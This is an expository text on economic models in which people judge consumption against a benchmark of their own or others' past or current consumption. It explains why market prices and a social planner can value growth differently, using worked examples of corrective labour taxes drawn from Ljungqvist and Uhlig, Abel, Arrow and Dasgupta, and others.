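# Internal and External Habits: Why Markets and a Social Planner Can Value Economic Growth Differently

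## Utility measured against a benchmark

Economists usually assume that the satisfaction people get from consumption depends only on how much they themselves consume. An older view holds that people judge their consumption against a benchmark, which may be their own past consumption or the consumption of people around them. When the benchmark is other people's consumption, each household's spending makes other households less satisfied with their own. Prices reflect only what people will give up for their own gains, so they can overstate what economic growth is worth to society as a whole. This matters for any calculation that infers the value of growth from market behaviour, including estimates of how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for growth driven by artificial intelligence.

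### Utility, markets and the planner

Utility is a number that economists attach to a person's situation, with higher numbers for situations the person prefers. Marginal utility is the gain in utility from one more unit of consumption, and it normally falls as consumption rises: a hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The most common formula is isoelastic utility,

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

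where c is consumption and γ, the curvature, sets how fast marginal utility falls. Marginal utility here equals c^(−γ). At γ = 1, where the natural logarithm of c replaces the formula, doubling a person's consumption halves marginal utility. At γ = 2 it cuts marginal utility to a quarter. Curvature also governs attitudes to risk, because a person who loses more utility from a bad outcome than they gain from an equally large good one will pay to avoid the gamble.

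Most models in this literature contain a large number of identical people, so one of them, the representative consumer, can stand for all. In a competitive equilibrium, each person makes the best choice available to them, taking prices and everyone else's behaviour as given, and prices adjust until these choices are consistent with what the economy can produce. Here c denotes one person's consumption and C denotes the average. Since everyone is identical, c equals C in equilibrium, but each person still takes C as given because no single person can change it.

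A planner is an imagined decision-maker who maximises everyone's utility and knows that c and C move together. In the simplest textbook economy, the planner and the market reach the same result. Their results differ when there is an externality, an effect of one person's choices on others that no price covers, such as a factory's smoke. A corrective tax puts a price on the harm, so a factory owner who thinks only of profit still takes account of it. Consumption also becomes an externality if the benchmark is other people's consumption.

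### Whose consumption, and when

Benchmarks differ in whose consumption they include and when that consumption took place. An internal habit is a benchmark based on a person's own past consumption. The person can foresee that consuming more this year will raise the standard by which they judge next year's consumption. An external habit is a benchmark based on other people's consumption, either now (a current benchmark) or in the past (a lagged benchmark).

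The terms for these benchmarks vary across papers. *By Force of Habit* (Campbell and Cochrane, 1999) uses "habit" for both kinds, while *Equity Premia with Benchmark Levels of Consumption* (Abel, 2006) reserves "habit formation" for a person's own past and calls the other kind "consumption externalities". *Tax Policy and Aggregate Demand Management Under Catching Up with the Joneses* (Ljungqvist and Uhlig) calls external habits "keeping up with the Joneses" when the benchmark is current and "catching up" when it is lagged.

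### Difference and ratio

There are two standard ways to put a benchmark X into the utility function. In the difference form a person subtracts a fraction α of the benchmark from their own consumption:

u = (c − αX)^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

In the ratio form they divide by the benchmark raised to a power η:

u = (c / X^η)^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

Setting α or η to zero gives ordinary isoelastic utility. The expression c / X^η equals c^(1−η) × (c/X)^η, a geometric average of a person's consumption and their consumption relative to the benchmark, with weight η on the latter. At η = 1, only relative consumption matters.

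The two forms behave differently when consumption falls. The difference form requires c to stay above αX, so αX works like a subsistence level, and a person close to it becomes extremely averse to risk. Local curvature is γ divided by the share of consumption that lies above αX. Someone who consumes 100 therefore has a curvature of 2γ when αX is 50 and 10γ when αX is 90. In the ratio form with an external benchmark, risk aversion stays at γ whatever happens to consumption. Abel chose the ratio form partly because it yields exact formulas for asset prices.

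A benchmark can also affect a person in two ways, which the economists Dupor and Liu distinguished in 2002. Jealousy means that a rise in X lowers utility. Emulation means that a rise in X raises the marginal utility of the person's own consumption, so that they want more of it. (Dupor and Liu called emulation "keeping up with the Joneses", a phrase that has other uses too.) Both formulas imply jealousy whenever the weight on the benchmark is positive, but emulation depends on the formula. In the difference form, marginal utility is (c − αX)^(−γ), which always rises with X. In the ratio form, it is c^(−γ) × X^(η(γ−1)), which rises with X only if γ exceeds 1. At γ = 1 the ratio form becomes ln c − η ln X, so a neighbour's new car makes the person worse off but doesn't change how much they want one themselves.

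The distinction between emulation and jealousy matters because evidence about one need not be evidence about the other. *Optimal Taxation When Consumers Have Endogenous Benchmark Levels of Consumption* (Abel, 2003) reports Dupor and Liu's finding that asset prices depend on emulation, while how consumption compares with the planner's choice depends on jealousy.

### Abel's function of 1990

The clearest way to see internal and external habits side by side is the function that Abel (1990), in *Asset Prices under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses*, introduced. It uses the ratio form with a benchmark from the previous period:

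X_t = c_(t−1)^D × C_(t−1)^(1−D).

The parameter D determines whose past consumption sets the benchmark. At D = 1, the benchmark is the person's own consumption last period, which makes the habit internal. At D = 0, it is average consumption last period, which makes the habit external with a lag. Values in between mix the two.

What D changes is the cost that a person sees when deciding whether to consume a little more today. The simplest case is γ = 1, with β as the discount factor, the weight on next period's utility relative to this period's. One more unit of consumption today then adds to lifetime utility

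(1/c_t) × (1 − ηDβ).

The term 1/c_t is today's enjoyment, and the subtracted term is how much a higher benchmark reduces tomorrow's enjoyment. If η = 0.5 and β = 0.96, a person with an internal habit (D = 1) counts only 52 percent of today's enjoyment as net gain, because the rest is offset by their own lower enjoyment tomorrow. When D = 0, the person counts all of it. A higher benchmark still reduces tomorrow's enjoyment, but one person's spending barely affects the average, and the small harm it does is spread over everyone else.

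When all people are identical, own and average consumption follow the same path in equilibrium, so a given consumption path yields the same utility at D = 0 and D = 1, although the incentives differ. Abel later widened the benchmark to include current average consumption, which made current and lagged external habits special cases of one formula.

### From Duesenberry to the equity premium

In 1949, James Duesenberry based a theory of consumption and saving on relative consumption. He wrote that Americans might believe they worked for a Buick rather than a Chevrolet because the Buick was faster or more comfortable, but that self-esteem could still be part of the motive. In 1973, Ryder and Heal modeled satisfaction as depending on both a person's past consumption and their social surroundings.

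The idea became popular in finance for a different reason. In 1985 Mehra and Prescott showed that over almost a century American stocks had returned 6.18 percentage points a year more than riskless bills, and that the standard model fell far short of explaining this gap, called the equity premium. In that model investors demand extra return from stocks because stocks do badly when marginal utility is high. But consumption per person is very smooth. Campbell and Cochrane put its standard deviation at 1.22 percent a year in postwar data, and calculated that ordinary isoelastic utility would need a curvature of at least 41 to match the reward for bearing stock market risk. With curvature that high, people would want to borrow heavily against a richer future. If they discount the future at all, the model predicts a riskless interest rate above 90 percent a year, while the actual rate is about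 1 percent.

A benchmark in the difference form avoids this problem. Suppose consumption is 100, αX is 94 and γ is 2. A 1 percent fall in consumption reduces the amount above αX from 6 to 5 and raises marginal utility by 44 percent. Without the benchmark, the same fall would raise marginal utility by about 2 percent. Investors in such an economy are very averse to recessions, and therefore to stocks, even though γ is modest. Campbell and Cochrane used similar numbers, with γ = 2 and a local curvature of 35 in normal times.

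Several models of utility measured against a benchmark appeared within a decade. Constantinides (1990), in *Habit Formation*, used an internal habit, and Galí (1994), in *Keeping Up with the Joneses*, studied people who care about others' current consumption.

| Model | Whose consumption | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantinides, 1990 | own | past | difference |
| Abel, 1990 | own, others' or a mixture | past | ratio |
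| Galí, 1994 | others' | now | ratio |
| Campbell and Cochrane, 1999 | others' | past, adjusting slowly | difference |
| Ljungqvist and Uhlig, 2000 | others' | now, or past | difference |

This work did not settle whose consumption people use as their benchmark. Abel found that, for some parameter values, either an internal or an external habit could produce a premium as large as the historical one. Campbell and Cochrane chose an external habit in part because it simplified the algebra. Grishchenko (2007) found in *Internal vs External Habit Formation* that an internal habit with a long memory fitted American stock returns better. Even the success in explaining the premium is open to doubt. Chapman (2002) argues in *Does Intrinsic Habit Formation Actually Resolve the Equity Premium Puzzle?* that the explanatory power of Constantinides' model comes from data before 1948.

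Data on the wider economy are no better at distinguishing internal from external habits. Dennis (2008), in *Consumption-Habits in a New Keynesian Business Cycle Model*, fitted a model of American inflation, consumption and interest rates to data from 1983 to 2004, once with each kind of habit. He estimated α at 0.83 with an internal habit and 0.82 with an external one, and the two versions implied almost the same fluctuations. The choice between them hardly matters for forecasting a recession, but it is decisive for judging whether people consume too much, because one person's consumption harms others only when the habit is external.

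Finance researchers had little reason to ask what external habits implied for policy. In 2000 Ljungqvist and Uhlig remarked that research on asset prices had made heavy use of these habits but had rarely explored that question. The neglect was specific to finance. Duesenberry had already derived corrective taxes for consumption externalities, as had Boskin and Sheshinski in 1978. When economists did study welfare in the finance models, some of the results were odd. Ljungqvist and Uhlig's *Optimal Endowment Destruction under Campbell-Cochrane Habit Formation* showed that, with the preferences in Campbell and Cochrane's model, a society can become better off by destroying some of what it has.

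### If everyone's consumption doubles

The private valuation of a gain is how much a person would give up for it if everyone else's consumption stayed the same. People trading in markets act on this valuation. The planner's valuation is how much is worth giving up for the same gain when everyone receives it and everyone makes the sacrifice.

In the ratio form with a current benchmark and η = 0.5, someone who doubles their consumption alone doubles c / X^η, the quantity that enters their utility. If everyone doubles their consumption together, that quantity rises by only 41 percent. At η = 1 it does not rise at all, so nobody is better off. Abel excludes this case when he studies taxes because his planner would be indifferent to a doubling of everyone's consumption. In the difference form with α = 0.5, a person who doubles their consumption alone triples the amount they have above αX. If everyone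 doubles together, that amount doubles, just as consumption itself would in a world without comparisons.

Asset prices may not show whether people value consumption only relative to a benchmark. Abel describes a special case of Galí's model in which only relative consumption matters (η = 1, with a current benchmark). Stocks and bonds there have exactly the prices they would have if people had logarithmic utility and no benchmark, whatever the value of γ. An observer with perfect data on returns could not tell the two economies apart, even though doubling everyone's consumption would make people much better off in the economy without a benchmark and no better off in the other. How much people would actually gain if everyone's consumption doubled, and whether market prices show that gain, depends on which of these economies the actual one resembles, and how closely.

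## Why comparison with others leads to overconsumption

Someone deciding whether to work an extra hour for a larger car weighs the car against the free time, but ignores how much worse off the neighbours will feel by comparison. When everyone decides this way, people can work and consume more than they would if they could all agree to cut back. Whether they overconsume, and by how much, depends on what people compare.

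### The market and the planner in one model

The simplest proof comes from Ljungqvist and Uhlig. In their economy many identical people work and consume what they produce. Nobody can save, so each period stands alone. Utility has the difference form with a current benchmark, minus a cost of work:

[(c − αC)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1 − γ) − A × n.

Here n is the amount a person works and A is the disutility of each unit of work. Subtracting 1 in the first term shifts all utility values equally, so it doesn't affect people's choices. A person who works n produces θn, where θ is productivity. Ljungqvist and Uhlig assume that people compare their consumption with others', competing over the biggest car or house, but don't compare their leisure.

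Consider first what a person does when left alone. One more unit of consumption takes 1/θ units of work, which costs A/θ in utility. It adds (c − αC)^(−γ), because the person takes the average C as given. They work up to the point where the two are equal, which gives

c = αC + (θ/A)^(1/γ).

With γ = 2, α = 0.5 and θ = A = 1, the rule becomes c = 0.5C + 1. If everyone else consumed 1, a person would want 1.5. But everyone is in the same position, so the average would rise to 1.5, and then each would want 1.75. Consumption converges to 2, where people want the same amount as others have. In general, the market settles at C = (θ/A)^(1/γ) / (1 − α).

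For the planner, one more unit for everyone raises the amount above the benchmark by only 1 − α, since the benchmark rises too, while the cost in work is the same as before. The planner therefore stops earlier, at

C* = [(1 − α)θ/A]^(1/γ) / (1 − α),

which is 1.41 in the example. Utility is −2 in the market and about −1.83 under the planner. People have less above the benchmark (0.71 instead of 1), but they work 1.41 units instead of 2, and the saving in work outweighs the loss. The net gain is equivalent to relieving each person of about 9 percent of the work they do in the market.

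A tax on labour income can bring the market to the planner's outcome. Suppose the government takes a share τ of earnings and hands the revenue back in equal lump sums, which don't depend on how much the recipient works. A person now keeps only 1 − τ of each extra unit produced and chooses

c = αC + [(1 − τ)θ/A]^(1/γ).

This matches the planner's outcome when τ = α, which is Ljungqvist and Uhlig's Proposition 1. In the example, the tax is 50 percent. Each person earns 1.41, pays 0.71 and gets 0.71 back, so the tax only lowers the personal reward for working more to match the benefit to society.

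The tax doesn't depend on curvature or productivity. It is also the same in booms and recessions, whereas with a lagged benchmark the best tax varies over the business cycle. But the amount of overconsumption does depend on curvature. With α = 0.5, market consumption is twice what the planner would choose at γ = 1, 41 percent more at γ = 2 and 7 percent more at γ = 10. People whose marginal utility falls steeply don't change their consumption much when the reward for work changes, so overconsumption can be small even when the corrective tax is high.

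"Overconsumption" here means consuming more than the planner would choose for people who make these comparisons, not more than they would consume if they stopped comparing. With α = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, everyone would consume 1. The planner's choice is higher, at 1.41, because even the planner has to keep people's consumption well above αC when they compare.

### More envy, more productivity and more risk

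If comparisons become stronger, so that α rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example, the same formulas imply that market consumption rises from 2 to 2.5 and utility falls from −2 to −2.5. In the model in *Keeping Up with "The Joneses"* (Langtry, 2023), people's reference points come from social comparisons, and if even a few people compare more strongly, everyone consumes more and is worse off. Langtry also finds that a higher marginal cost of consumption can raise welfare.

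That result has a counterpart in Ljungqvist and Uhlig's economy. Without the tax, higher productivity makes everyone worse off whenever γ is smaller than α. With γ = 0.25 and α = 0.5, a 10 percent rise in productivity lowers utility from −2 to about −2.22, because people work much more in response to the better reward, and much of their extra output only raises the benchmark. This loss occurs only when curvature is very low. At γ = 1 or above, the range that asset-pricing models with benchmarks generally use, higher productivity always helps in this model, with or without the tax. So overconsumption alone doesn't make growth harmful, although it can reduce how much people benefit from it.

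Comparison also makes individuals more averse to risk than the planner. Suppose γ = 2, α = 0.5, and consumption fluctuates around its mean with a standard deviation of 10 percent. By Ljungqvist and Uhlig's approximation, a person would give up about 2 percent of consumption to eliminate fluctuations that affect only them. The planner would give up only about 1 percent to eliminate fluctuations of the same size across the whole economy, because when everyone's consumption falls, the benchmark falls too. An economist who measured people's aversion to private gambles and applied it to recessions would overstate the cost of recessions by a factor of 1/(1 − α), which is two here.

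Suppose the whole economy fluctuates, and an insurer offers to steady one person's consumption while everyone else's continues to rise and fall. At α = 0.5, the offer is worth nothing to that person. If average consumption moves between 90 and 110 and the person's consumption moves with it, the amount they have above half the average moves between 45 and 55. If the insurer holds their consumption at 100, that amount still moves between 45 and 55, but it falls when the average rises. For α above 0.5, the person would pay to avoid the insurance. How much a person will pay for protection therefore depends on whether the people they compare themselves with are also protected.

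### Jealousy creates the excess

Ljungqvist and Uhlig's utility function implies both jealousy and emulation. Dupor and Liu showed in *Jealousy and Equilibrium Overconsumption* (2003) that jealousy causes the excess, although emulation produces the escalation from 1.5 to 1.75 and on to 2.

If everyone cut consumption slightly from its market level, each person would lose some utility from consuming less and gain some from working less. These two effects cancel, because otherwise people would already have chosen differently. The only remaining effect comes from the fall in average consumption. If people are jealous, this fall makes them better off, so the market was consuming too much. This result holds for any utility function that depends on own consumption, average consumption and work, whether or not the fall in average consumption also changes how much people want to consume.

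The corrective tax equals the harm that one more unit of average consumption does to a person, divided by the benefit of one more unit of their own, both measured at the planner's outcome. This ratio is α in the difference form and η in the ratio form, whatever the curvature of the utility function.

Emulation matters for asset prices because they depend on how much an extra unit of consumption is worth in one situation compared with another. Papers define emulation differently. The definition used so far requires only that the marginal utility of consumption rise with C. Dupor and Liu's definition, as described in *Choosing to keep up with the Joneses* (Barnett, Bhattacharya and Bunzel, 2008), requires the marginal utility of consumption to rise relative to that of leisure.

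When utility from leisure is a separate term, as in Ljungqvist and Uhlig's model, the definitions agree. They differ if consumption and leisure multiply each other. For example, if the ratio form c / X^η is multiplied by leisure, with γ = 2 and a current benchmark, a rise in others' consumption increases the marginal utility of consumption and of leisure in the same proportion. People then have no reason to work longer, so there is no emulation in Dupor and Liu's sense, even though the marginal utility of consumption has risen. The comparison would not affect hours of work, but it could still affect asset prices.

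### Jealousy that leaves no trace in behaviour

Logarithmic utility, which has jealousy but no emulation, shows how much can stay hidden. Let utility be

ln c − η ln C − n,

with productivity equal to 1. Everyone works until the marginal utility of their own consumption, 1/c, equals the cost of work, which is 1, so everyone consumes 1. They would do the same if η were zero. The planner counts both logarithms, which combine to (1 − η) ln C, and chooses C = 1 − η. At η = 0.5 the planner wants everyone to consume half as much as they do, and a tax of 50 percent would bring this about.

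Economists could not infer η from what these people buy or how long they work. These people respond to wage and price changes, and value every stock and bond, exactly as people without a benchmark would. The special case of Galí's model in which people care only about relative consumption, yet asset prices are ordinary, is an extreme version of the same problem. Here the problem arises for every η, including small ones.

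The sign of the effect can't be inferred from the market outcome either. If +η ln C replaces −η ln C, people take pleasure in others' consumption, perhaps because a well-kept street is nicer to live in. The market still settles at 1, but the planner now wants more than 1, and the right policy is a subsidy on work.

Emulation can also occur without jealousy. Adding 0.5C to the utility function in the first example gives people a direct benefit from others' consumption. Because they take C as given, the extra term doesn't change their behaviour, and market consumption still rises to 2. At that point, the direct benefit exactly offsets the harm from the higher benchmark, so the planner would also choose 2.

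| Utility, before subtracting work | Market consumes | Planner chooses | Best tax on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/c (no comparison) | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 − 1/(c − 0.5C) | 2 | 1.41 | 50 percent |
| 1 − 1/(c − 0.5C) + 0.5C | 2 | 2 | none |
| ln c − 0.5 ln C | 1 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| ln c + 0.5 ln C | 1 | 1.5 | subsidy of 50 percent |

The second and third rows describe people who behave identically in every market, and so do the fourth and fifth. More generally, adding any function of average consumption to a utility function, or subtracting one, does not change any prediction about what individuals do. Behaviour can provide evidence of emulation, but inferring jealousy from that evidence requires an assumption about the form of utility, such as the ratio form, where one parameter η governs both.

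Arrow and Dasgupta (2009), in *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure*, observe that surveys of well-being point strongly to relative consumption, while studies of household spending find little sign of it. In one study they cite, Kapteyn and colleagues found that winning the Dutch postcode lottery had essentially no effect on what the winners' neighbours consumed. This result counts against emulation, but it is compatible with considerable jealousy if utility is close to logarithmic. Arrow and Dasgupta's explanation for the conflicting evidence covers a wider set of utility functions, including all those in which the harm from average consumption is a separate term proportional to the benefit from one's own.

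Evidence on jealousy has to come from something other than ordinary purchases, which don't let people choose what others have. Researchers can ask people how satisfied they are, or have them choose between situations that differ in both what they and others have. Yamada, Sato and Nakamoto ran such choice experiments in Japan and found jealousy on average, though respondents differed. This is evidence against the last row of the table as a description of the typical respondent. However, people's answers may not match how they would feel in the situation itself.

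### When people also compare leisure

The case for taxing work assumes that people compare what they buy but not how much free time they have. To show why this assumption matters, Arrow and Dasgupta begin with an economy that produces two goods, both of which people compare. The market produces the right mix if the ratio of the benefit from one's own consumption to the harm from everyone else's is the same for both goods. Buying more of one good means buying less of the other, so the reduced harm to others from the second offsets the added harm from the first.

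Leisure can take the place of the second good. Suppose a person divides one unit of time between work and leisure, produces one unit of consumption per unit of work, and has utility

ln c − η ln C + ln l − μ ln L,

where l is their own leisure, L is average leisure and μ is the weight on comparing it. Since no individual can change C or L, everyone splits their time equally and consumes 0.5. With η = 0.5 and μ = 0, the planner wants only a third of the time spent on work. When μ is also 0.5, the planner agrees with the market. If people compare leisure more strongly than consumption, say μ = 0.75, the planner wants two thirds of the time spent on work, so the market works too little. The corrective tax is (η − μ)/(1 − μ), which depends on the difference between the two weights and turns into a subsidy when leisure has the higher one.

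Arrow and Dasgupta establish the general results in an economy where people can also save, so whoever consumes more today will compare worse with others tomorrow. If people compare consumption but not leisure, they consume more and work longer than the planner would choose once the economy reaches its long-run steady state. If they compare both, the market matches the planner's choices for a class of utility functions, but for others people work too much or too little. Arrow and Dasgupta conclude that the familiar picture of a rat race, which others have used to argue for a general consumption tax or limits on working hours, is not a reliable guide.

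Their result is mathematically sound, but the exact balance it needs looks unlikely. In surveys by Solnick and Hemenway, about half of the respondents preferred a world in which they had less income but more than others. Only a few made the corresponding choice about vacation time, which suggests that μ is well below η. However, Arrow and Dasgupta point out that much modern leisure takes the form of visible consumption, such as travel and entertainment, and Thorstein Veblen thought people displayed leisure as well. If a holiday abroad counts as leisure, people probably compare some of their leisure. A partial offset reduces the tax without eliminating it. With η = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, the tax falls from 50 percent to 33 percent.

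With η = μ = 0.5, comparison devalues consumption and leisure equally, so people divide their time correctly and no tax on work is needed. But if everyone's consumption doubled, each person would gain only half as much utility as someone whose consumption doubled alone. The market would therefore still overvalue consumption relative to anything that people don't compare.

### Unequal people and different circles

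All of these models assume identical people who compare themselves with the average. Everyone therefore gains from the corrective tax, since they all cut back by the same amount and get back what they pay. Ljungqvist and Uhlig cite Mats Persson's finding that when incomes differ and people care about relative income, high taxes can still make everyone better off, provided that pre-tax incomes are not too far apart. If the gap is larger, some people lose, and judging the tax requires weighing their losses against others' gains.

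The average may also be the wrong benchmark. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins 2021) models people who envy those above them and may feel either rivalry or sympathy towards those below. Comparison with the average is the special case in which people dislike spending by richer and poorer people equally. Someone who sympathises with a poorer neighbour is better off when that neighbour spends more, so the neighbour's spending creates a positive externality instead of a negative one.

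Barnett and colleagues let people in their model choose whether to compare themselves with others. A person who consumes more than the average gets extra utility from being ahead, while anyone at or below the average gets only ordinary utility from consumption. People of high ability choose to keep up, and the others drop out. Those who keep up consume more and have less leisure than they would if they dropped out. In one version of the model, if being ahead makes each unit of consumption worth 50 percent more to them, they take a third less leisure than the dropouts at the same wage. A rise in average consumption hurts only those who are keeping up, so a tax that reduced the average would not help the dropouts by reducing envy, although they might still benefit from its lump-sum payments. The size of the correction would then depend on how many people keep up, which Barnett and colleagues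 show can rise with inequality.

### Comparing happiness instead of goods

Courty and Engineer (2019), in *A pure hedonic theory of utility and status*, challenge the link between envy and inefficiency in another way. They propose that people compare how well their lives are going, not what they own. Each person has a primary utility, which comes from their own consumption, leisure and so on, and a status utility, which depends on the difference between their total utility and a weighted sum of other people's. Happier people therefore have higher status, which makes them happier still.

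Suppose Ann has a primary utility of 10 and Bob has 6, and each adds a quarter of the difference between their own total utility and the other's. Ann's total is then 12 and Bob's is 4, so comparison doubles the gap between them from 4 to 8. Ann gains a quarter of that gap, or 2, and Bob loses the same amount. Here the gain and loss cancel out, but Courty and Engineer find that in the most relevant cases status comparison lowers combined utility, and that average utility may fall substantially.

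Yet neither of them behaves differently. Ann's total rises with her own primary utility as long as the comparisons are not too intense, and she can't change Bob's. The same is true for Bob, so each makes the same choices about work and spending as they would if the other didn't exist. A tax that discouraged both of them from working would lower both primary utilities and correct nothing. Courty and Engineer prove that this kind of status comparison changes neither the market outcome nor the set of efficient outcomes, those where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Envy can still justify redistribution, because greater equality raises average utility in the cases they consider most relevant.

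In Ljungqvist and Uhlig's model, people envy a neighbour's large house and ignore the nights he worked to buy it, whereas in Courty and Engineer's, those nights reduce their envy. If the neighbour has chosen his hours well, one more hour of work leaves him no happier than before, so in their model it gives nobody more reason to envy him, and the externality disappears.

Courty and Engineer argue that their theory can accommodate the survey evidence about income and vacations, which Arrow and Dasgupta's theory has difficulty explaining. They also note that theories of status can be indistinguishable in the data but have very different implications for welfare, which makes their own theory hard to rule out with the usual evidence. A finding that people are less satisfied when their neighbours earn more fits both theories, since neighbours who earn more probably have better lives overall. To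 tell the theories apart, one would have to know whether people mind a neighbour's higher income as much when the neighbour gave up sleep and free time to earn it.

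## Benchmarks from the past: other people's consumption and one's own

The standard people compare their consumption with usually takes time to form. The neighbours' new kitchen may not bother anyone until a year later, and a raise may feel like a luxury at first and ordinary later. This benchmark can be other people's past consumption or a person's own, and the case for a corrective tax depends on which it is.

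### When others' past consumption sets the standard

Ljungqvist and Uhlig studied a lagged benchmark in the same economy of work and consumption, with no saving. In place of αC, each person now subtracts a benchmark that follows average consumption with a delay:

X_t = (1 − φ)αC_(t−1) + φX_(t−1).

φ is the share of last year's benchmark that carries over. At φ = 0, the benchmark is α times last year's average consumption. At φ = 0.9, it moves only a tenth of the way toward its long-run level each year, so people take many years to get used to a richer society.

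A person left alone consumes X_t + (θ/A)^(1/γ), as before. With γ = 2, α = 0.5, θ = A = 1 and φ = 0, consumption now escalates year by year instead of all at once. If everyone consumed 1 last year, they consume 1.5 this year and 1.75 next year, and approach 2 over time.

The planner's rule contains a term that the individual's rule lacks:

(C_t − X_t)^(−γ) = A/θ_t + α(1 − φ)μ_t.

The left side is the enjoyment from one more unit of consumption, and A/θ_t is the work it takes. The last term is the harm from a higher benchmark. If everyone consumes one more unit today, next year's benchmark rises by α(1 − φ), and μ_t is the harm per unit of that increase, including the harm in later years while part of the increase persists.

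In a steady state this harm is easy to add up. The extra unit raises the benchmark by α(1 − φ) next year, by φ times that amount the year after, and so on. With the discount factor β, the total harm, as a share of today's enjoyment, is

αβ(1 − φ) × (1 + βφ + (βφ)² + …) = αβ(1 − φ) / (1 − βφ).

This is also the steady-state tax on earnings that brings the market to the planner's outcome. At φ = 0 the tax equals αβ. It would be α with a current benchmark, but here the harm occurs a year later and is discounted by β. With β = 0.97, the tax is 19.4 percent for α = 0.2, 48.5 percent for α = 0.5 and 77.6 percent for α = 0.8. A slower benchmark reduces the tax only because people discount the future. At α = 0.5, raising φ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the tax from 48.5 to 38 percent.

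### Booms, recessions and the size of the loss

With a lagged benchmark the best tax depends on how productive the economy is today compared with the years in which people will feel the higher benchmark. Ljungqvist and Uhlig's Proposition 2 gives the tax as

τ_t / (1 − τ_t) = [αβ(1 − φ) / (1 − δψ)] × [ψ + (1 − ψ)/(1 − δ) × θ_t/θ̄].

Here θ̄ is normal productivity, ψ is roughly the share of any departure from normal that lasts into the next year, and δ is β(φ + α(1 − φ)). The tax rises with θ_t, so it is higher in booms. Goods take little work to make in a boom, but consuming them raises the benchmark for later years, when goods take more work to make. If the boom is likely to last, the tax rises less, because people can keep up with the higher benchmark more easily. Ljungqvist and Uhlig reach the Keynesian conclusion that policy should cool booms and stimulate the economy in recessions, though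 they call their reasons unorthodox.

With α = 0.8, φ = 0 and ψ = 0.9, a 1 percent rise in productivity raises the best tax from 77.60 to 77.66 percent. Because people keep so little of their earnings at these rates, even this small increase means that their take-home reward for work rises by 0.74 percent instead of 1 percent. Consumption therefore responds about a quarter less than it would under a constant tax.

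To measure what the taxes achieve, Ljungqvist and Uhlig simulated 10,000 random histories of productivity, each 1,100 periods long, and discarded the first 100 periods of each. They calculated average welfare with no tax, with a tax fixed at its steady-state level and with a tax that varied optimally. They compared each result with welfare in a planner's economy where productivity never changes. The welfare loss is the percentage of consumption that one person in the planner's economy would have to lose to be as badly off as in the economy being compared. The table shows the losses without any tax, for productivity shocks with a standard deviation of 1 percent.

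| α | Steady-state tax | Loss without tax, γ = 1.5 | Loss without tax, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.4 percent | 1.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 0.5 | 48.5 percent | 7.8 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 0.8 | 77.6 percent | 11.8 percent | 2.9 percent |

The fixed tax removes nearly all of this loss. Varying it over the business cycle never adds more than 0.007 percent of consumption, even when the shocks are four times as large. The losses are smaller at γ = 5 because people overconsume less when their utility has high curvature. At α = 0.8, steady-state consumption in the market is 2.7 times the planner's choice when γ = 1.5, but only 1.35 times when γ = 5.

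These percentages describe a cut in one person's consumption when her benchmark does not change. At α = 0.8, only a fifth of her consumption lies above the benchmark, so a 12 percent cut removes about 59 percent of the part that gives her utility. If everyone's consumption fell and the benchmark fell with it, consumption would have to drop by 59 percent to lower her utility as much. The loss looks small in the table because the private valuation of consumption is five times the planner's.

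The results also depend on the benchmark being linear in past consumption. In an earlier version of the paper, *Catching up with the Keynesians* (1998), Ljungqvist and Uhlig used parameter values from Campbell and Cochrane's asset-pricing model and arrived at taxes of around 50 percent. But they also found that with Campbell and Cochrane's nonlinear benchmark, people could be better off bunching their consumption than spreading it out, so a tax that simply discourages consumption would not be the obvious remedy.

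### When the past is one's own

Now let the benchmark consist of the person's own past consumption, with the same α and φ:

x_t = (1 − φ)αc_(t−1) + φx_(t−1).

The person foresees this effect, so their best choice satisfies

(c_t − x_t)^(−γ) = A/θ_t + α(1 − φ)μ_t,

where μ_t is now the harm that a higher benchmark does to the person's own future. Apart from the small letters, this is the planner's rule. The person maximises the same utility function as the planner, faces the same technology and expects the benchmark to move in the same way, so they make the same choice without a tax. Ljungqvist and Uhlig themselves describe the best outcome under external habits as the solution to a planner's problem with habit formation. Their planner treats society as one person who has to live with the standards they set.

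With γ = 2, α = 0.5, β = 0.97 and φ = 0, people with an internal habit consume 1.44 in the steady state, which is what the planner would choose, while people with an external habit consume 2. If the government mistook an internal habit for an external one and taxed earnings at 48.5 percent, people with an internal habit would consume only 1.03. Their utility would fall from −1.83 to −1.97, almost as low as the −2 that people with an external habit get without a tax. Dennis estimates that α is near 0.82 in the United States for either kind of habit. In this model, that would imply a tax of about 80 percent if the habit is external and no tax if it is internal.

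With the ratio form, if γ is below 1, a person could consume nothing in one year, lower next year's benchmark to zero and get infinite utility from whatever they consumed then. In *Growth, Habit Formation, and Catching-up with the Joneses*, Alonso-Carrera, Caballé and Raurich derive conditions that rule out such plans. If such plans were possible, a planner would have the same option, so person and planner would still agree, but the usual marginal conditions would no longer describe their choices.

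### The same growth, valued differently

Suppose utility is ln c_t − η ln X_t, where X_t is last year's consumption. Without the benchmark X_t, a permanent doubling of consumption would raise utility by ln 2, or about 0.69, in every year.

With an external habit and η = 0.5, if only one person's consumption doubles, that person gains 0.69 every year, because the benchmark, average consumption, hardly changes. If everyone's consumption doubles, each person gains 0.69 in the first year but 0.35 in every later year, because the benchmark has doubled too. With an internal habit, a person whose consumption doubles gains 0.69 in the first year and 0.35 in every later year, whether or not anyone else's consumption changes.

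The next table shows the sum of these gains over time, with β = 0.97, as a share of what the doubling would be worth without a benchmark. The gains measure how much extra work people would accept in exchange for the doubling, assuming that nobody compares leisure.

| Benchmark | One person gains alone | Everyone gains |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| others' past consumption | 100 percent | 51.5 percent |
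| own past consumption | 51.5 percent | 51.5 percent |

The kind of habit affects only the private valuation. The planner's valuation is the same for both kinds, because identical people get the same utility from a given consumption path either way.

A strong internal habit can therefore make growth worth very little without making market prices wrong. At η = 0.9, a permanent doubling of consumption is worth 13 percent of what it would be worth without a benchmark. At η = 1, it makes people better off for only one year. But people who foresee this won't work hard for the doubling, and an economist who observes how little they'll give up for it will value it correctly. Evidence that people adapt to higher incomes therefore doesn't by itself show that markets overvalue growth.

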